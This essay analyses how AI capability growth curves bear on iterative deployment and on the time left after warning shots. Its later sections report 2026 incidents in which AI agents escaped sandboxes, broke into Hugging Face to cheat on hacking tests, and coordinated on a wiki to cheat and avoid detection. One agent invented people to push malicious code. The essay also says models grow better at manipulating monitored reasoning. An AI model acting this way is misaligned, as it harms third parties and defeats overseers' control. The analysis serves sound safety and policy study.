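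Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. They treated the shortfall as an error in the predicted speed. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's steep final stretch would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The early data were not enough to distinguish a super-exponential curve that runs late from an exponential curve that runs on time.

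The same group no longer relies on the horizon alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) objected that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon trend should be super-exponential, and that the answer can change a forecast enormously. The group preferred to track uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

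Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani interpret AI progress as S-shaped in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found that growth had passed its inflection point, where it stops speeding up, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the leading models released around then had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be between three and four hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that when the paper appeared, and Opus 4.6 reached about three times as much.

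Much of this result comes from how the error was measured. Ge, Bastani and Bastani minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR uses logarithms. In minutes, missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% counts for more than missing GPT-4 by a factor of three, so the last few models largely determine the curve. The authors acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

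Their second model does better. It multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, and roughly follows METR's seven-month projection until July 2026 before flattening. AI models from early 2026 had already exceeded that projection, and METR's November update showed no general levelling off. But the approach allows each new breakthrough its own S-curve, so continued growth can always be attributed to another breakthrough. METR describes a related problem with single logistic curves. When the data come only from the left-hand side of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements produce wildly different estimated ceilings.

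### Looking at the feedback loop directly

Another approach is to examine whether AI is speeding up AI research, since that would bend the curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) looks at this in three stages. The inputs are researchers' use of AI agents, the cost of that use compared with the cost of their labour, and how researchers spend their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' views. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number.

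In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

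The inputs have grown faster. By September, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from June, when agents still put in less work than people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher hit a record in August, but computing power had also grown a lot, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from agents. Fortune (2026) notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once.

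The strongest evidence of faster output comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports the main result that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this result puts the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress on the scenario's other measures had been running behind it.

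A doubled pace changes the shape of the curve only if the pace keeps rising, and the published data fit several histories. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could suggest a single step up when the Mythos models arrived, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

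Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links and asks what the new evidence shows about each:

- Better AI supplies more research labour. This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour increases total research effort. A doubled pace without a matching surge in computing power rules out the view that chips hold everything back already, but they could still become a bottleneck later.
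- More effort improves AI. Some recent progress came from improvements that happened to be easy to find, such as reinforcement learning, so this link looks slightly stronger.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had expected, and that an explosion afterwards is somewhat more likely but could "still go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to double or triple the pace of progress.

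Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart overrate AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard for an employee at the research group Epoch AI.

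It is weaker evidence about the shape of growth. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone, in which case even an excellent agent would struggle to reach 80%. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the growth.

### The shape depends on the scale

Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate from 23% to 46%. Measured by failure rate, the same improvement is a drop of less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

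Chess ratings have the same ambiguity. In the standard system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius does for temperature. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not whether the latest gain was bigger than the one before, which a claim about shape requires.

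METR's scale is uneven in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes a reanalysis that used the data to determine how the time a task takes humans converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour in February 2025. Part of the speed-up since 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because the horizon rose from one hour to 12 over the next year, doubling about every 100 days, and that growth was entirely above the easy stretch.

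A time horizon can even become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance q of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. Its chance of completing an x-hour task is e^(−qx), and its horizon is 0.69/q hours. Now let q start at 10% and fall by the same amount every month until it reaches zero after two years. The horizon after t months is

6.9 × 24/(24 − t) hours

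which is the hyperbola from the four-curve comparison, starting at 6.9 hours. Taking logarithms would not remove the infinity, but plotting mistakes instead of hours turns it into a straight line that reaches zero. An agent with an infinite horizon would no longer fail at well-specified software tasks because of their length. It might still be poor at choosing a research question or designing a useful test.

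### Why better data may not settle it

Ord argues that measurements of current growth can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion. Whether growth becomes singular depends on what happens at capabilities far above today's. Acceleration measured now could stop when chips run short or growth reaches a ceiling, and a steady exponential could start to accelerate once AI takes over the last part of research that people still do.

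Even a curve that is already hyperbolic can be hard to detect in time. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. In the four-curve comparison, the hyperbola does not exceed the exponential by that factor until about month 21, three months before it reaches infinity. A nine-month response lag with a twofold margin becomes too long at about month 6, 15 months earlier. Measuring many models would reveal the difference sooner, but only if the tasks stayed hard enough to test newer models and the errors were not all in the same direction.

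### What a strategist can still measure

A security team can measure how much time it has to respond without a scale of capability, by recording the dates when a model first shows a dangerous ability and when a later model first defeats the protection against it. If the dates are eight months apart, a response that takes nine months is too slow, whatever the shape of the curve. Repeating this for successive protections shows whether the available time is shrinking, although each interval also depends on how strong the protection was.

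Generation times can also be measured, and they bear directly on whether growth can become infinite. Release dates give a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by about two and a half months. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (METR, 2026) and of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (METR, 2026), at intervals of 84 and 69 days. These intervals show no clear trend, and they are a poor measure of generation time because companies use models internally before release and successive releases may share the same initial training. Developers could provide better figures by recording when each system starts contributing to research and when the successor it helped build does the same.

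A company could measure the loop's strength by giving comparable research teams the same computing power but different generations of AI. The results would show how much each generation adds to research output, whereas OpenAI's figures also reflect growth in chips. They would apply only to the generations tested.

The response lag is often easier to measure than capability. METR wrote in January 2026 that it was working to raise the ceiling of its tests. Models reached that ceiling by May, and the update with much longer tasks came out in November. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown more than fivefold between January and November.

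## When does releasing AI step by step give society time to learn?

METR took most of a year to release tests long enough for the newest models. OpenAI has long relied on iterative deployment as another way to find out what its models do. It lets people use each model before it releases a stronger one.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry misplaced but says it led the company to discover this strategy, iterative deployment.

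OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition lets people see what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. It adds that planning without that experience is difficult because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. OpenAI therefore wanted to deploy weaker systems first and avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

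Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the strategy to the shape of progress. If AI will jump from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI had once expected such a jump but now expected continuous progress, which would let developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

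OpenAI's 2023 essay favoured both developing and releasing AI early, though early release does not require early development. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning from outside the company. Chips keep getting better and more plentiful, so a long delay could create an overhang, meaning spare computing power that someone could later apply to AI all at once. Using the chips as they arrive makes a sudden jump in capability less likely. A slowdown may also be easier to agree on while only a few companies lead. And a month during takeoff may be more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and regulators can respond to systems that already exist.

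Readers of that essay disagreed about how much a month during takeoff is worth compared with a month before it. One guessed that a pause gains six months now and loses three later, so pausing is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another thought that, for safety research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it. A more basic objection was that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can do little except make takeoff start sooner. If so, a company that hurries shortens the time before takeoff without making takeoff any slower.

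### Four conditions

For society to learn from each release, four things have to be true:

- **Carry-over:** each system resembles the next closely enough for lessons to remain useful.
- **Exposure:** failures show up when people use the system.
- **Timing:** the lessons arrive before the next system does.
- **Survival:** society can recover from the failures at each step.

OpenAI's statements touch on all of these, but they don't test them against different growth curves. The response-lag test can be extended to do so. Let τ be the learning time, which is the time it takes for a failure to show up in use plus the response lag that follows. Suppose lessons carry over to systems up to m times as capable. The interval between releases must then be at least τ, and capability must rise by no more than a factor of m in that interval. Both are possible only if

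A(t + τ) / A(t) ≤ m

Smaller and more frequent releases don't solve this problem. If a company releases a model every month and lessons take nine months to learn, the lessons from one model can first be applied to the ninth model after it. By then, capability has grown as much as it would have with larger, less frequent releases.

The table applies this to the four curves that start at 1 and reach 2 after twelve months. It uses m = 2, which assumes that lessons carry over one doubling, and counts the doublings between 1 and 16 that last long enough to learn from.

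| Curve | Learning takes 15 months | 9 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | None | The first | The first three |
| Exponential | None | All | All |
| Logistic with ceiling 16 | Only the doubling from 4 to 8 | All it completes | All it completes |
| Quadratic | All but the first | All | All |

When capability grows exponentially, a fixed lag has the same effect at every step. If the steps are 12 months apart, a society that needs 15 months to learn from each one has to cut its learning time to under 12.

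On the hyperbola, only a limited number of doublings last long enough to learn from, and halving the learning time adds just one. A one-month learning time allows four doublings, and a half-month learning time allows five. Acceleration without a singularity also leaves a limited number of usable doublings, but halving the learning time can add many more. On the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, the first three doublings take 3.7, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and the fourth takes just under one. A one-month learning time therefore allows three doublings, and a half-month learning time allows fourteen.

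Acceleration shortens the last steps, which is a problem for the argument that time during takeoff is worth the most. Between levels 8 and 16, society has twelve months to learn on the exponential and six weeks on the hyperbola. In 2023, OpenAI expected that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the capabilities of leading models as "rapidly accelerating".

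A jump in capability prevents lessons about one system from carrying over to the next, whatever the overall speed of progress. If capability goes from 2 to 16 in one step, even a year of study at level 2 teaches people about a system eight times weaker than the next one. The developer can still introduce the new system gradually. OpenAI suggests limiting it to trusted users, for example, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. But people are then learning from the dangerous system rather than a safer predecessor, so the success of gradual release depends mostly on whether they can survive the system's first failures.

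Whether society survives an AI failure depends more on how capable the system is than on how it became that capable. Suppose a failure at capability level 16 would be irreversible. Every continuous growth curve that reaches level 16 passes through levels 2, 4 and 8 first, so each curve gives society the same number of rehearsals. The shape of the curve determines how long each rehearsal lasts, and bounded growth might stop before level 16.

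Calling progress "continuous" therefore settles less than OpenAI's 2025 statement suggests. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked what OpenAI meant by the word. As forecasters usually use it, even very steep progress can be continuous, so continuity supports the idea that lessons from one system carry over to the next but doesn't settle whether society will have time to learn them.

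### Who is learning, and how quickly?

Wide release can shorten the time it takes to learn about an AI system's failures. Suppose a failure happens once in a million conversations. A company whose staff hold 10,000 conversations a day would wait 100 days, on average, to see it once. If the public holds 100 million a day, it happens about 100 times daily. But slower harms, such as changes in how firms hire or how children learn, may take years to show, however many people use the system.

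Using a model reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that use reveals failures, but weaker evidence about whether society can keep up, because OpenAI was fixing its own model and no outside institution had to change.

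Institutions take much longer to learn than companies do. Suppose a developer needs two months to learn from a model and a legislature needs eighteen. If capability doubles every twelve months, the developer always keeps up, but on the hyperbola it falls behind at month 20. The legislature is too slow from the start in both cases.

OpenAI has acknowledged part of this problem. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) distinguishes a future in which AI spreads like earlier technologies from one in which superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, develops at unprecedented speed. In the second, the company wrote, society would struggle to adapt in the normal way, and ordinary regulation probably couldn't do much either. By September 2026, Lehane was warning on OpenAI's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), that time was running out to establish lasting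 safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions responsible for governing it.

### The curve that society sees

Companies use models internally before releasing them, whereas we have so far assumed that society encounters each system as soon as it is built. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. Months can pass between internal use and release. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When OpenAI described its problems with that model on 20 July, it had restored only limited internal access.

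A constant release delay matters little when capability grows exponentially. If capability doubles every twelve months and the public gets each system three months late, the internal system is always 1.19 times as capable as the public one. With the same delay on the hyperbola, the public falls further and further behind, and the ratio rises from 1.25 at month 12 to 2 at month 21 and 4 at month 23.

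If the delay before release grows, smooth progress inside a company can look like a jump from outside. Suppose internal capability doubles every four months. With a release every three months, each public model is 1.68 times as capable as the last. If the company then releases nothing for a year, the next model is eight times as capable as the last public one. Society has had no intermediate systems to learn from, even though the company's researchers saw three ordinary doublings.

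Companies often have good reasons for holding a model back. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it planned more testing and security work before any release, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Governments can also intervene. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns.

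Delaying a release makes the eventual step larger only if development continues in the meantime. In August, OpenAI also slowed its training, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about how smaller models behave. Pausing both training and release stops the gap between internal and public models from widening. Staggered access also helps, because a few customers can find problems before everyone else has to deal with them.

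Outsiders can also learn from information about a model they cannot use. Lehane says that OpenAI is developing a framework for reporting serious misbehaviour by its models, including during internal use. The company has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A regulator could use such figures to see whether progress inside the company is speeding up or slowing down. They would be less useful to a school or a hospital, which needs to learn how the system affects its own work.

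Even when a company releases a model promptly, people may not gain experience with what it can do. In November 2025, OpenAI described the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do as "immense". Most of the public can therefore go from simple chatbots to capable agents in a single step, even if a company releases its models in small, regular ones.

### Does behaviour change as smoothly as capability?

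Some dangerous traits may appear only above a certain level of capability. A model that cannot tell whether anyone is watching cannot behave well only when watched, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger model that can tell will behave. A small gain in capability could then change behaviour a lot. Persistence had this effect in OpenAI's long-running model, which often looked for a way around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

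Gradual improvement in a model's skill can still produce a threshold in danger, because the chances of success at each step of a plan multiply. Suppose a harmful plan takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the plan about once in 70,000 attempts. At 90% it succeeds about once in 190, and at 98% more than once in three.

The best reply to the objection uses the same example. A developer that moved in small steps could measure the success rate on each part of the plan when it was 80%, and would probably see the whole plan succeed occasionally when that rate reached 90%. Small steps also keep the systems that help with oversight close in ability to the systems they oversee. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* gives the example of using GPT-5 to help align GPT-6 (make it act as people intend). That should work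 better if GPT-6 is only somewhat more capable than GPT-5.

The reply works well for traits limited by a model's lack of skill. It works badly for concealment, because a model that got better at hiding its misbehaviour would seem to fail less often. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes a related problem in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that the company's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they act, is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating it. He also warns that the values a model learns in training may not carry over to new situations. OpenAI had already conceded in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

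In the inequality above, m may therefore fall as capability rises, so iterative deployment can fail even on a steady exponential. If capability doubles every twelve months and each lesson takes nine months to learn, capability grows by a factor of 1.68 before the lesson takes effect. That growth is acceptable while lessons carry over to systems twice as capable, but too much once they carry over only to systems 1.5 times as capable.

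Pachocki expects further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years. These need not be jumps in the strict sense, because many intermediate models have appeared since the first reasoning models in 2023. But when m is shrinking, a run of fast, ordinary improvements could be as hard to learn from as a true jump.

### Does early release speed up the race?

Releasing a model shows rivals what is possible and gives investors a reason to fund those rivals. In a 2023 essay, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that might eventually outweigh the benefits of deployment, and promised to change its plans significantly if they did. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the essay to a hypothetical statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat.

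If early releases attract more investment, the harm depends on whether the effect repeats. A single burst of investment makes progress faster without changing its shape. But if each release earns money that buys more chips, which bring the next release sooner, early deployment strengthens the money loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It could then help turn steady growth into accelerating growth, and use up the time for learning that it was meant to provide.

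The defence is that withholding a model may achieve little if someone else soon releases a similar one. If a rival is three months behind, withholding the model gives society at most three more months before it has to deal with the technology, and nobody outside the company learns from the model in that time. This defence is weaker for the leading company, particularly if its own releases are the reason the rival is only three months behind.

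Competition can also directly shorten the interval between releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, the least careful rival can determine how much time society has to learn. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the 2025 safety statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence that strong usually takes a long time to gather, so if capabilities are accelerating, it would tend to arrive after the next model.

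OpenAI's position has since changed. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. If developers agreed on firm limits, the time between steps could depend on how quickly people learn rather than on how quickly rivals release their systems.

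## How much time does a warning shot leave?

Relying on warning shots requires less of society than learning from every new system, because one limited, visible failure may be enough to make people protect themselves against a much worse one.

The failure only helps if it happens while AI is still too weak to do irreversible damage. Someone has to notice it, and people with the power to act have to believe that it points to a larger danger. The protection they choose then has to work before AI reaches the dangerous level. If the warning comes at capability w and the danger starts at capability d, the time available is

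t(d) − t(w)

where t(x) is the date when capability reaches x. Noticing, believing and acting all have to fit into that interval.

### From the warning to the danger

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its capability reaches 8. For each of the four curves that start at 1 and reach 2 after twelve months, the table gives the months left after a warning.

| Curve | Warning at 1 | Warning at 2 | Warning at 4 |
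|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 53 | 41 | 24 |
| Logistic with ceiling 16 | 43 | 31 | 17 |
| Exponential | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hyperbola | 21 | 9 | 3 |

An earlier warning adds the most time where growth is not accelerating. A warning at level 2 instead of level 4 adds 17 months on the quadratic, 13 on the logistic and 12 on the exponential, but only 6 on the hyperbola. Those six months may still matter more than the larger gains on the other curves, because they triple the time available. A nine-month response is fast enough after any warning in the first three rows. On the hyperbola, it arrives just in time after a warning at level 2 and six months late after a warning at level 4.

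Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is. If it is 16 instead of 8, a warning at level 4 leaves 24 months instead of 12 on the exponential, but only 4.5 instead of 3 on the hyperbola. However high the dangerous level is, a warning at level w on this hyperbola leaves at most 24/w months, because the curve reaches infinity by then. Making society tougher, so that only stronger systems endanger it, therefore adds little time if growth is hyperbolic.

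These figures say nothing about how long people actually take to respond. A series of incidents in 2026 gives some real response times.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. AI agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report.

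| Date | Days since the first sign | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 0 | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging each other and getting onto the internet without permission |
| 27 June | 32 | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are misusing an internal service, and they let the test run |
| 5 July | 40 | Staff discover that agents have taken over the service, and shut it down |
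| 7 July | 42 | Hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | 43–48 | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 51 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | 54–55 | OpenAI receives another alert and finds evidence linking its own agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | 56 | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 25 July | 60 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
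| 18 August | 84 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes detecting and analysing it largely with the company's own AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

How quickly OpenAI responded depends on which event counts as the warning. It disclosed its part eight days after the break-in ended and stopped the model four days later. But if the events of late May were the warning, OpenAI took two months to stop the model, and the break-in happened during that time. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

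### The other incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to press for malicious code to be approved in a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

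The activity began on 25 July. An alert came on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The public learned of it on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, a risk it had considered acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

The third incident took much longer to come out. In May, OpenAI agents began using a little-visited German wiki to swap tips on cheating at their tasks and avoiding detection, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents made more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers found them in late August and published their findings on 4 September, more than three months after the activity began. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI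 officials had known for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that they knew before the Hugging Face breach, citing, among other evidence, visits from OpenAI's network just before the activity stopped.

Researchers soon identified other affected sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). On 5 October the foundation behind Wikipedia reported unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents from earlier in the year (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

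Anthropic had the longest known delay between an incident and its discovery. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant ones. If capability doubles every four months, systems become more than three times as capable during a seven-month delay, before anyone begins to respond.

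### How the companies responded

The companies acted within weeks of the incidents becoming public. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for an immediate pause. They warned of a risk that development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems, which is partly a concern about the shape of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

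If the statement leads to working tools, governments and companies could respond faster to later warnings, because they would already have a way to slow down.

The pauses came next. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had already resumed. (Anthropic's longer delay in November was not, according to its chief executive, a response to any incident.)

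These pauses are evidence that a warning can change what companies do, but both were short and voluntary. Twelve days before Anthropic's disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Companies can also weaken voluntary commitments before they are needed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

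It is also unclear how much the breach contributed to OpenAI's pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that specific incident (Fortune, 2026).

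The pause had another trigger. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI had already promised to pause development at that level. An ordinary test result, tied to that promise, may have done as much to bring about the pause as the accident did. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raises the possibility that political pressure also contributed, because Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action a week earlier.

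### How governments responded

Lawmakers proposed rules quickly, but making a rule binding takes longer. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. On 7 September, 48 days after the disclosure, no US law required OpenAI even to report such incidents, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November. They did, but the new House does not sit until January 2027, almost six months after the breach.

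The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. By 7 September the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, though it would not say when. Having a rule in force saves the time it takes to pass one, but the rule may cover only the warnings its drafters foresaw. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU code of practice apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents is not clearly either.

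### Which responses fit which curve?

OpenAI took about 60 days from the first sign to stop the research model, and 84 to announce the training pause. On the hyperbola, a warning at level 4 leaves three months, which is enough time for both steps but probably not for a new American law. On the exponential, the same warning leaves a year, which might be enough for Congress to hold hearings and pass something. The shape of growth therefore affects who can respond in time. If growth accelerates, a late warning may leave time only for voluntary action by companies.

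Even the 60-day figure is generous, because stopping one model does not provide a working protection. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who argues that human delays used to create gaps between models, which gave researchers and society time to adapt. Hammond expects that once AI fully automates its own development, a gain like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will take a day at most, instead of three to six months. This is a guess, since nobody has seen such a process. If he is right, at least 60 such gains would occur between a warning and a response that took 60 days.

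The companies have tried to shorten the first part of the delay. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if the alert proves real or if they cannot tell within another 30 minutes.

The second rule, which treats uncertainty as a reason to stop, may matter more than the first, because on 27 June an alert did reach OpenAI's staff, who investigated and decided the test could continue. But faster alarms do little to speed up legislation, so as companies improve their monitoring, slow institutions will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

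### Explaining a warning away

Early warnings leave the most time but are the easiest to dismiss. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Most people weren't worried, because they knew it couldn't (Fortune, March 2026). People have good reason to ignore a system that is too weak to cause serious harm, but one strong enough to convince them may leave only a few months.

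The 2026 incidents were convincing enough to change company policy, but people still discounted them. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that calling software "rogue" treats it like a person and obscures the real issues. OpenAI's technical report describes the breach as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

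The more serious version of this argument is that the tests invited the behaviour. OpenAI and AISI had asked models to hack and switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

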